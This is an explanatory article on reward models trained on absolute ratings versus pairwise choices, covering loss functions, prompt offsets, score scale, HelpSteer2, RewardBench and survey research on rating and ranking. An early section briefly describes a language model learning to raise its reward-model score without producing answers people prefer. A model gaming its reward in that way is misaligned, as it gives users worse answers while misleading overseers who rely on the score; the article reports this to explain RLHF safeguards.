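# Reward models trained on absolute ratings and on pairwise choices

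## What are rating-trained and pairwise-trained reward models?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the score, meant to reflect how good a person would judge the response to be. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, which makes it fluent but not necessarily useful. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, and people cannot grade every answer a language model produces during training. So developers collect a limited number of human judgments, train a reward model to imitate them, and use it to score the rest.

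People can give those judgments in two forms. In an absolute rating, a person grades one response on a fixed scale, such as 3 out of 4 for helpfulness. In a pairwise choice, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A model that learns to predict absolute ratings is called a regression reward model, because "regression" is the statistical term for predicting a quantity. A model that learns from pairwise choices is usually called a Bradley-Terry model, after the two statisticians who published the underlying formula in 1952.

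### Training a language model against a score

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Labellers then ranked the resulting model's answers to other prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the language model answered prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

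The quantity that the language model learns to raise in this last step is not quite the raw score:

total reward = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the response and r(x, y) the reward model's score. π(y | x) is the probability the language model now gives that response, π₀(y | x) is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning, and β is a small positive constant. The subtracted term grows as the language model shifts towards responses that it was unlikely to produce before reinforcement learning.

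That brake is there because a reward model only approximates human judgment, and a language model can learn to raise its score without giving answers people prefer. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured this effect in Anthropic's 2022 assistant. They split their human data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a language model against one of the two. The two reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used to train the language model gave higher scores than the other.

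A reward model can also improve answers without further training the language model. In best-of-n, the language model generates n responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Bai and colleagues, who call this rejection sampling, mostly used n = 16. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter whether the highest is 3.9 or −12.

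### One network, two losses

Both kinds of reward model start from a pretrained language model and alter it in the same way. Inside a language model, the text becomes long lists of numbers called hidden states, which each layer of the network refines. Normally a last layer turns the final hidden state into probabilities for the next word. Ouyang and colleagues removed that layer and had the network output a single number instead. The replacement is usually a linear layer, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results:

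r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

In this formula, h(x, y) is the network's hidden state at the end of the response, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. A reward model that predicts several rated qualities, or attributes, has a separate w and b for each, so one pass through the network produces a score for every attribute.

Training adjusts the network's weights to make a loss, a measure of error, as small as possible. The loss is where the two methods part. For an absolute rating s, a regression reward model uses the squared error:

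loss = (r(x, y) − s)²

If people rated a response 3 for helpfulness and the model predicts 2.5, the loss is the squared error, 0.5² = 0.25. A prediction of 3.5 gives the same loss, and a prediction of 1 gives a loss of 4. With five attributes, the loss is the average of the five squared errors. If people gave the response 3, 4, 4, 1 and 2, and the model predicts 2.5, 3.5, 3.8, 1.4 and 2.0, the squared errors are 0.25, 0.25, 0.04, 0.16 and 0, and the loss is 0.14. Each rating is a target value, and the loss is zero when the model predicts all of them exactly.

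A pairwise choice supplies no target value. It records only that a person preferred response A to response B. To turn this into a loss, the Bradley-Terry model assumes that the difference between two scores fixes the chance of each choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, called the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a chance of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

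loss = −log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

Here are four cases in which a person preferred A:

| Score of A | Score of B | Difference | Predicted chance of preferring A | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 101.5 | 100.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |

The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's, but it never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart, though more and more weakly. The last row has the same loss as the first because adding a constant to both scores doesn't change the difference between them. Since the loss doesn't determine this constant, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores after training so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero.

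A Bradley-Terry model needs pairs of responses only during training. After that, it reads one prompt and one response and returns one score, as a regression model does. Comparing two responses means running the model on each and subtracting one score from the other. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) also built models that read both responses together and write out which is better. Those models can need as much computation as generating hundreds of words, while a Bradley-Terry or regression model needs about as much as a language model uses to generate one word.

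### Where pairwise training came from

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, worked on simulated robots and Atari games. They showed people two video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which showed better behaviour. They asked for comparisons rather than scores because people's comparisons were more consistent, particularly on the robot tasks. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

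They also tested whether the form of the data mattered even without human inconsistency. They replaced human judgments with the simulator's true reward, then fitted one reward model to that number by squared error and another to comparisons derived from it. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the reward varied so much that the exact number was hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better. This is weak evidence about language models, because a true reward with a widely varying scale is not much like a person's rating from 0 to 4.

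The method reached language models within two years. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces it from a 2019 experiment in which people chose the best of four texts, through work on summaries that used pairs, to general chatbots. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Each ranking gave between six and 36 pairs, and the reward model's loss was averaged over all of them. The same labellers also gave absolute ratings from 1 to 7, but OpenAI used these to evaluate finished models, not to train the reward model.

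At Anthropic, crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn and picked the more helpful one. In separate sessions designed to provoke bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful one. This produced more than 160,000 choices. The interface also let crowdworkers mark how strongly they preferred a response, but Bai and colleagues used this only to drop the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal.

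### Where rating regression came from

Absolute ratings are not new either. Bai and colleagues point out that Google's chatbot LaMDA, also from 2022, relied on them, though without reinforcement learning. The work that led to leading rating-trained reward models began at the chip maker NVIDIA, with a method that needed no reward model in the usual sense. In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected that RLHF commonly reduces feedback to a single dimension and builds in values that users cannot adjust afterwards. In their method, one model labels training texts with attributes such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity, and a language model then learns to write text that fits requested labels.

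The labelling model is the ancestor of the regression reward model. In SteerLM it was itself a language model. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, replaced it with a regression model, a linear output for each attribute on top of the final hidden state, and found that this worked better. They also collected new ratings to train it, covering 37,120 responses with up to four to a prompt. Annotators rated every response separately from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

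- helpfulness, the overall judgment
- correctness, meaning all the relevant facts and no errors
- coherence, meaning consistency and clarity
- complexity, meaning how much expertise it would take to write the response
- verbosity, meaning the amount of detail

They preferred ratings partly to reduce labeling work. The number of ratings grows in proportion to the number of responses, while the number of pairs grows with the square of that number. This argument holds if people judge every pair separately, but it is weaker for OpenAI's procedure, where one ranking of nine responses produced all 36 pairs.

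Most of the evidence on ratings and choices is based on the successor dataset. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) collected 10,681 prompts with two responses each, and kept the five attributes and the scale from 0 to 4. More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. NVIDIA's models wrote most of the responses, and another company's model and human writers wrote the rest. The two responses to a prompt always came from different sources.

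At least three people rated each response, where HelpSteer had used one. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated it, which brought the average to 3.41 raters per response. The team averaged the three ratings that agreed best and discarded the rest, about half of all annotations. Agreement between annotators on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Some of that rise came from clearer guidelines, and some came from discarding ratings that disagreed. The annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, because the team found that this gave better-calibrated scores, so they had a comparison in mind even though they gave each response an absolute rating.

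The team used these ratings to train Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a regression model with five outputs. To rank responses, the team combined the outputs into a weighted sum, with weights of 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.74 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity. The response from the earlier example, with predicted scores of 2.5, 3.5, 3.8, 1.4 and 2.0, would get a total of about 5.1. This total is not on the 0-to-4 scale, so anyone who wants to know a response's predicted helpfulness has to read the helpfulness output by itself.

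### What RewardBench measures

Nemotron-4-340B-Reward became known for ranking first on RewardBench in June 2024, with 92.0%. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced this test, a collection of trios that each contain a prompt, a better response and a worse one. Its main part has 2,985 trios in four categories: ordinary chat, harder chat where both responses are decent, safety, and reasoning. A reward model gets a trio right if it scores the better response higher, so guessing would earn about 50%. The overall result is the average of the four category results.

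NVIDIA's 92.0% on RewardBench depends slightly on the weights, which the team chose by a fine-grained search. The team reported that helpfulness alone would have scored one point lower, so a one-point difference between two reward models on the leaderboard may come from this kind of tuning.

A larger limitation is that RewardBench measures only which of two scores is higher. Suppose people would rate two responses 2 and 1. A model that gives them 3.9 and 3.8 gets full credit, and so does one that gives them −5 and −30. The test therefore cannot show whether a regression model has learned how good a response is by itself, which is the information ratings add to an ordering. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), still emphasizes accuracy but uses new prompts gathered from people, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it on average.

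### Why a fair comparison had to wait

By mid-2024 both methods had produced strong reward models, but from different data. If a regression model had beaten a Bradley-Terry model, the cause might have been its prompts, its responses or its more careful annotators. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues wrote that a fair test would need the same prompts and responses for both models, labels collected from people in the form each model trains on, and annotations good enough that noise wouldn't hide a difference. They knew of no public dataset that met all these conditions.

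Ratings can be converted into pairwise choices by treating the higher-rated of two responses as the winner. The HelpSteer2 team did this when it needed pairs for another training method. It had to discard every pair with equal helpfulness ratings, which left 7,221 of roughly 10,000 training pairs. When two responses both deserve a 3, one can still be better, but the ratings don't show which. In early experiments on Bradley-Terry reward models, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that such conversion gave "comparatively lackluster" results, though they give no figures.

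Open Assistant, an older dataset built by volunteers, came close. It held both rankings and ratings of responses, but its quality was weak. The HelpSteer2 team trained the same 70-billion-parameter language model as a regression reward model on each dataset separately. On RewardBench's harder chat category, the Open Assistant version scored 59.2%, not far above guessing, and the HelpSteer2 version scored 80.3%.

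NVIDIA already had the missing labels. After rating the two responses to a prompt, the HelpSteer2 annotators had also recorded which one they preferred, by how much, and why. NVIDIA had not released these preferences because it lacked the resources for experiments that would show their value. It released them in October 2024, along with the first comparison of the two methods on the same responses.

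## What can each kind of data tell a reward model?

Ratings and pairwise choices would teach a reward model different things even if annotators never made mistakes. Only a rating places a response on a scale that applies to every prompt. Without such a scale, a reward model can give responses badly wrong scores that its training loss does not penalize.

### What choices within a prompt leave open

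Take any reward model r and add a constant c(x), the prompt offset, to its scores for all responses to prompt x. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the offset cancels:

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on this difference, so r and r′ have the same loss. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore call the Bradley-Terry model underdetermined. For every reward model that fits a set of choices, infinitely many others with different offsets fit equally well.

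Suppose people rate two answers to a tax question 4 and 3, and two answers to a chess question 1 and 0. In both cases they would choose the first answer over the second. Here are three reward models that agree with those choices:

| | Human rating | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, first answer | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tax, second answer | 3 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Chess, first answer | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
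| Chess, second answer | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Bradley-Terry loss | | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Squared error | | 0 | 6.25 | 9 |

Model 3 scores two bad chess answers above two good tax answers, yet its Bradley-Terry loss is as low as that of Model 1, which matches every rating. More choices of the same kind wouldn't help, because comparing the two chess answers with each other can't show that both are poor.

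Squared error does penalize a wrong offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, split the error for one prompt into two parts:

average squared error = (average score − average rating)² + variance of the individual errors

An offset changes only the first part. For Model 3, the first part is 9 for each prompt and the second is 0, so all of its error comes from offsets.

To find out what models learn from the first part of the loss, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models on HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. One version used the whole loss, another used average ratings shuffled among the prompts, and a third left the first part out. Each model then picked the 30% it scored highest from all responses to 1,123 other prompts. Among models with 1.7 billion parameters, the version with the correct averages picked responses with human ratings 0.12 points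 higher, on average, than the version without averages. The version without averages was slightly better at ordering two responses to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%), so accuracy within prompts doesn't measure everything the model learned from the average ratings.

How much a reward model can learn from these averages depends on the dataset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much of the variation in ratings lies between prompts. A result of 0 means that two responses to the same prompt are no more alike in rating than responses to different prompts. The result was 0.26 for HelpSteer's validation data and −0.01 for HelpSteer2's. Pairs like the tax and chess answers therefore appear in HelpSteer2 about as often as they would by chance. The ratings still show that one pair is good and another bad, but a network can predict little of this from the prompt alone. The two datasets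 differ in their responses, annotators and rating procedures, and the study could not separate the effects of these differences.

### Where a trained network's offsets come from

A trained Bradley-Terry model still gives every response a number, so it has some offset for every prompt. That offset comes from generalization, the way a network applies what it learned on some texts to others, because the labels don't determine it. The same weights score responses to all prompts, so if answers with invented facts lost in thousands of training pairs, the network will probably give such answers low scores on any prompt, even compared with answers to other prompts.

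Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, found that these offsets are far from random. They had five language models answer 4,000 prompts 32 times each, and averaged the scores that a Bradley-Terry reward model gave to each set of 32 answers. They then used a linear formula to predict these averages from the prompts alone. For one reward model, the formula explained 46% to 59% of the variation on new prompts, depending on which language model had answered. This would have been impossible if the offsets were arbitrary. However, the averages reflect both the offset and how well the language model handled the prompt.

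Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest that a single scale for all prompts may be easiest for a network to learn when it sees many prompts with only a few responses to each. They also suggest that some responses, such as refusals, may lose regardless of the prompt, which would give different prompts a common reference point. They call both ideas speculation.

An offset that comes from generalization can be partly right. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found correlations between 0.40 and 0.58 between reward models' average scores for HelpSteer prompts and the average human ratings. When they replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlations fell to between −0.03 and 0.15, so the models had been using the prompt. But on HelpSteer2, where human ratings hardly cluster by prompt, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores.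 Three of those models were trained on pairwise choices and three on ratings, so training on ratings evidently doesn't guarantee sensible offsets on new data.

Offsets cause trouble when developers combine several Bradley-Terry models to make their scores more reliable. Suppose one model scores two responses 1 and 0, and another scores them 6 and 5. They agree completely about the comparison. But a developer who cautiously takes the lower of the two models' scores will always get the first model's opinion, and the second might as well not exist. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small penalty to the loss:

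penalty = η ( r(x, A) + r(x, B) )²

Here η is a small positive constant. The penalty pulls the two scores for each training pair towards an average of zero, as in Model 2 above. This makes the offsets of different models comparable, but it also gives pairs of good responses and pairs of bad responses the same average score. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on labels for single responses don't need this penalty.

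### What sets the distance between two Bradley-Terry scores

Ratings come with a unit, one step on the scale, but pairwise choices don't. In the Bradley-Terry model's mathematics, the distance between two scores comes from how often people make each choice.

Suppose that many people compare responses A and B, and a share p of them choose A. If d is the score of A minus the score of B, the average loss is:

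average loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log( 1 − σ(d) )

Its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = p. Solving for d gives:

d = log( p / (1 − p) )

| People who choose A | Best gap between the scores |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 |
| 88% | 2.0 |
| 95% | 2.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 100% | no finite value |

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, state the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry model. Every response has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each response and chooses the response with the higher total. The differences between these biases follow a bell-shaped logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, the unit of the score is the spread of annotators' disagreement. If that spread halved, the scores of the same responses would be twice as far apart.

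A large gap therefore means that people agree about which response is better, not that one response is much better. If two answers are identical except for a typo, nearly everyone will choose the clean one, so the gap should be large. Two very different essays might split readers 55 to 45, a gap of only 0.2. Preference strength, an extra label for how much better the chosen response is, can supply some of the missing information.

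In practice, each pair usually has only one judgment, so there is no frequency to learn from. The observed share for the preferred response is then 100%, and the score gap that best fits it is infinite, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

Whether the scores grow without limit depends on the other pairs. Suppose the network's weights score every preferred response in the training data above its rival. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every score, and therefore the gap in every pair. A pair's loss is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.13 at 2, 0.02 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. No finite set of weights is best, since a larger multiple always has a lower loss. The scale of the finished model's scores then depends on when training stopped and whether the developers penalized large weights.

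Contradictory choices limit this growth. If ten pairs are so alike that the network can't tell one pair from another, and people preferred the shorter answer in seven and the longer one in three, the loss is lowest when the shorter answer scores log(7/3), or about 0.85, higher. A wider gap would increase the loss. Similar pairs can therefore substitute for repeated votes on one pair, provided the network doesn't memorize each example.

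*ResponseRank* (2025) describes a classical result that covers both the free offsets and the runaway scale, for a fixed set of items that each have their own score. Each comparison can be drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser. If you can follow the arrows from any item to any other, the choices determine all the scores, up to a single constant added to every one. In a typical reward-model dataset, each pair is compared once and shares no items with other pairs, so the choices don't fix the distance within a pair or the position of one pair relative to another.

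Sun and colleagues contrast reward models with Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by having people compare their answers. Its 130 language models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 each. A reward-model dataset with N responses often has only N/2 comparisons. That is too few to estimate a separate score for each response, so the network has to predict scores from features that many responses share. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the predicted gaps between scores approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The guarantee is weaker for pairs in which one response nearly always wins.

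A comparison also provides less information when nearly everyone would choose the same response. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) shows that, in a simple linear version of the model, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a person chooses the first response. This product is 0.25 for an even contest and about 0.01 when 99% of people would choose the same response. Developers who want accurate score gaps should therefore collect choices between responses of fairly similar quality, though annotators get these choices wrong most often.

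### What ratings leave out

Squared error keeps a regression model's scores from growing without limit, because it penalizes a score that is too high as much as one that is too low. But it also assumes that equal differences between ratings represent equal differences in quality, so that going from 1 to 2 is the same improvement as going from 4 to 5.

Likert ratings have an order, but the distances between them may not be equal. Going from 1 to 2 might mean that an answer became usable, while going from 3 to 4 might mean slightly better wording. Squared error treats both steps as the same size, which can change which response wins when the network is uncertain. Suppose one response is equally likely to deserve a 4 or a 1, and another certainly deserves a 2. The regression model predicts 2.5 for the first and 2 for the second, so it prefers the first. But suppose the ratings from 0 to 4 are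 really worth 0, 1, 6, 9 and 10 to users. Then the first response is worth 5.5 on average and the second is worth 6, so the model should prefer the second.

Ordinal regression can relax this assumption by using only the order of the labels and learning where the boundaries between them lie. WildReward-8B, one of the reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested, uses this method, although it learned from signs of user satisfaction in conversations rather than from annotators' ratings.

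A short scale also hides differences. Many pairs in HelpSteer2 have tied ratings, and squared error pulls the predictions for both responses to the same number, even if every reader would prefer one of them. In pairwise comparisons, annotators sometimes see no difference between two responses, but a standard Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that NVIDIA left such pairs out of its preference data for this reason. A regression model can learn from them that two quite different responses are equally good.

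Then there is averaging. Suppose half of the annotators rate a response 0 and the other half rate it 4. If the model predicts m, the average squared error is:

½ m² + ½ (4 − m)²

This is lowest at m = 2, which is also the best prediction for a response that everyone rates 2. The two responses therefore get the same score, even though people disagree about the first and all find the second dull. The error is 4 for the first response and 0 for the second, but a developer scoring a new response sees only the prediction.

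Pairwise choices can also hide disagreement among annotators. If half of them strongly prefer response A and half strongly prefer response B, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives both responses the same reward, as it would if no annotator had a preference. To measure disagreement, a developer has to keep the individual judgments or train a model to predict their whole distribution.

Cleaning the data can hide disagreement more thoroughly than averaging does. HelpSteer2 kept the three ratings that agreed most closely. If five annotators had rated a response 0, 0, 4, 4 and 4, the dataset would keep the three 4s and record a 4, with no trace of the two people who found the response useless.

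### Several attribute ratings or one overall choice

Ratings on several attributes keep apart qualities that a single score would merge. A developer can combine them afterwards, and change the combination without asking anyone to annotate again. Here are two invented responses, with the weights that NVIDIA used for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward:

| | Short answer | Long answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
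| Helpfulness | 3 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Correctness | 4 | 3 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 1 | 2 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | 1 | 3 | −0.33 |
| Weighted total | 5.84 | 5.21 | |
| Total if verbosity has no weight | 6.17 | 6.20 | |

The short answer scores higher under NVIDIA's weights. If a developer doesn't penalize length, the long answer scores slightly higher. On helpfulness alone, it scores a full point higher.

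The ratings don't determine which of these results is right. Somebody has to choose the weights, or choose a target and let a computer search for weights that reach it, as NVIDIA did. Either choice is a judgment about what users should get, and the annotators who supplied the ratings take no part in it. A weighted sum also fixes the trade-off between qualities. With these weights, losing one point of correctness lowers the score by the same amount in an answer about medicine doses as in a limerick.

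When annotators make one overall choice, they decide how much each quality matters. This is useful because they can adapt to the prompt, giving more weight to accuracy in one case and tone in another. But the label doesn't show how they weighed these qualities. If a long answer loses, the network has to infer from many other pairs whether the reason was an error or the length. It's also impossible to remove the annotators' dislike of long answers later while keeping their concern for accuracy.

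Annotators may also weigh qualities differently, and one score per response can't always represent their combined preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of circular preferences as an assumption of the Bradley-Terry model. But three reasonable people can produce a circle if they rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley-Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three responses the same score.

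Pairwise choices can also capture separate attributes. Annotators could choose the more correct response, then the clearer one, and so on. Anthropic did this in part by collecting separate choices for helpfulness and harmfulness.

### Is the Bradley-Terry model needed at all?

Sun and colleagues argue that learning from choices doesn't require everything the Bradley-Terry model estimates. Best-of-n needs only scores that put responses in the right order, a goal they call order consistency. Squaring a set of positive scores, or applying any other function that always increases, leaves the winner unchanged. The Bradley-Terry model is also trained to predict how often people will make each choice.

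Annotators make mistakes, so a model that agrees with their choices may not have found the true order. Sun and colleagues assume that mistakes become rarer as the difference in quality within a pair grows. They prove that if annotators are reliable on most pairs, a model that agrees with nearly all of their choices will also order nearly all pairs correctly.

This allows a simpler method, in which developers split each pair into two examples, label the winner 1 and the loser 0, and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the prompt and a single response. The score is the classifier's log-odds, log( p / (1 − p) ), where p is now its estimated chance that the response is a winner. Training no longer has to process the two responses together, so developers can use almost any classification software, including tools based on decision trees.

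But the classifier doesn't recover the missing information about quality, because each prompt contributes one winner and one loser no matter how good its responses are. The tax answers rated 4 and 3 get the labels 1 and 0, and so do the chess answers rated 1 and 0. The labels now pull each prompt's offset towards a definite value, but that value is about the same for every prompt.

Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models in more than 12,000 training runs, using responses from six language models to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. An existing reward model, used in place of people, provided the choices between responses, with mistakes added on purpose. It also scored the responses that each new reward model picked as the best of 500. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as mistakes became more common, but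 the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

This is good evidence that the Bradley-Terry loss isn't the only loss suited to choices, but weaker evidence that developers should abandon it. The simulated annotators made errors exactly as the theory assumes, and the reward models were small networks or decision trees that worked from fixed summaries of the text, whereas developers normally train the whole language model. The argument from order also applies better to best-of-n than to reinforcement learning, because in the formula for the total reward, doubling every r(x, y) has the same effect as halving β, so the size of the scores changes how far the language model moves.

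### Comparing answers to different prompts

Nothing in the Bradley-Terry formula requires the two responses to answer the same prompt. If a person compares answer A to prompt x₁ with answer C to prompt x₂, adding offsets changes the difference between their scores by:

c(x₁) − c(x₂)

The loss now stays the same only if the two offsets are equal. Suppose a person compares the second tax answer, rated 3, with the first chess answer, rated 1, and judges that the tax answer does its job better. Model 1 scores them 3 and 1, for a loss of 0.13. Model 2 scores them −0.5 and 0.5, for a loss of 1.31. Model 3 scores them 0 and 4, for a loss of 4.02. This comparison distinguishes the three models, which would be impossible with any number of choices within the two prompts.

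Comparisons between responses to different prompts link the prompts' scores. With enough of these comparisons, and wins in both directions, only one constant for the whole dataset remains free. Even then, the choices show only how responses compare with each other, and all of them might be bad. To say that a score above some threshold is good enough, a developer needs an outside reference, such as a few rated responses or the human-written answers that OpenAI used to set its zero point.

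Sun and colleagues also compared reward models trained on pairs drawn across prompts with ones trained on pairs within prompts, using 40,000 annotations for each. The models trained across prompts picked better responses on both datasets, with all six language models and all the training methods. But the test was to pick the best of 500 responses to the same prompt, and a prompt's offset shifts all of their scores equally, so it can't change which one is picked. Tying the offsets together therefore can't directly explain the gain.

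Their explanation is that two answers to the same prompt from the same language model tend to be about equally good, so annotators often mislabel them, while answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. To check this, they generated ten responses to each prompt and built two artificial datasets. When each pair consisted of the two middle-ranked responses, training on choices within prompts often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparisons across prompts helped a great deal. The advantage of comparisons across prompts mostly disappeared when each pair consisted of the best and worst responses. Randomly chosen pairs had score differences close to those of the middle-ranked pairs, so the problem is probably common in practice.

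This explanation assumes that how hard a comparison is depends only on the difference in quality. For people, switching between prompts may also be hard in itself. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, asked pairs of annotators to compare responses to the same prompt and responses to different prompts, about 2,000 comparisons in all. On summaries of Reddit posts, annotators agreed 69% of the time when both summaries were of the same post and 62% when they were of different posts. On general requests to an assistant, agreement was 70.1% within prompts and 68.8% across them. If wider quality gaps had made comparisons across prompts easier overall, agreement should have been higher there.

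Annotators can give information that choices between answers to the same prompt don't capture. Bansal and colleagues describe two responses to different prompts, each of which had lost to another answer to its own prompt. When annotators compared the two directly, they found that one answered its prompt better than the other did.

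## Do people judge the same way when they rate and when they compare?

If people compare two responses by silently grading each one and picking the higher grade, ratings converted into pairwise choices should match direct comparisons, apart from ties. Otherwise, the response with the higher rating will sometimes lose the direct comparison, and reward models trained on the two kinds of labels will learn different preferences.

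### Ratings and rankings in surveys

Survey researchers studied this question long before reward models existed. *The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) compared ratings with rankings using the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. Interviewers asked about 13 qualities a child might have, such as honesty, good manners and curiosity. *The Measurement of Values for Children* analyzes the answers of 973 parents in the same survey. Of these, 655 were randomly chosen to pick the three most desirable qualities and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important of those. The other 318 rated each quality separately on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important".

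On average, parents who ranked the qualities and parents who rated them put them in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.966, where 1 means identical orders. Honesty came first in both groups, and acting as a boy or girl should came last. But individual parents' answers followed different patterns in the two groups. Parents who ranked obedience and good manners highly tended to rank good judgment and curiosity low. Among parents who gave ratings, those who valued one set of qualities also tended to value the other, with a correlation of 0.68. This contradicts the idea, which Krosnick and Alwin describe in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, that associations between values should be the same in both formats.

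The likely cause is that some parents called nearly everything important. Only 3.4% of the ranking group put "acting as a boy or girl should" among their top three qualities, but 24.8% of the rating group called it extremely important. Ranking prevents this because moving one quality up moves another down. For the same reason, ranking can make two values look opposed when a parent cares about both, so neither pattern directly shows how the values are related. However, the rankings were easier to predict. Parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion explained 44% of the variation in how they ranked independence against obedience, and 27% in the corresponding ratings.

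An annotator may give nearly every response a 4. If a generous annotator rates one response and a strict one rates the other, the first may score higher for that reason alone. In a pairwise choice, the same annotator judges both responses, so generosity raises both equally and cancels out, as does any offset shared by all responses to a prompt.

### Speed and noise

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), Shah, Parekh and colleagues measured how noisy each format is. They ran seven experiments, each with 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Randomly chosen workers gave a number for every item, such as the age of a person in a photograph. The others saw the items in pairs and chose the one with the higher number.

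The team converted the numbers into choices by comparing consecutive answers, and counted a tie as half an error. Five tasks had true answers. For the other two, rating advertising slogans and search results, the error is how often workers disagreed with one another. The table uses figures from a later paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), some of which differ from the 2014 figures. For example, the error for numerical estimates of distance is 20% instead of 46%.

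| Task | Error, comparing | Error, giving numbers | Time, comparing | Time, giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of slogans | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
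| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons had fewer errors on six of the seven tasks. If people compared two items by estimating a number for each, their direct comparisons should be no more accurate than comparisons calculated from those numbers. Shah and colleagues conclude that people use a different process when they compare. But the evidence is strongest for tasks with a true answer. Judging a chatbot's response is more like judging slogans or search results, and comparisons had fewer errors on one of those tasks and more on the other.

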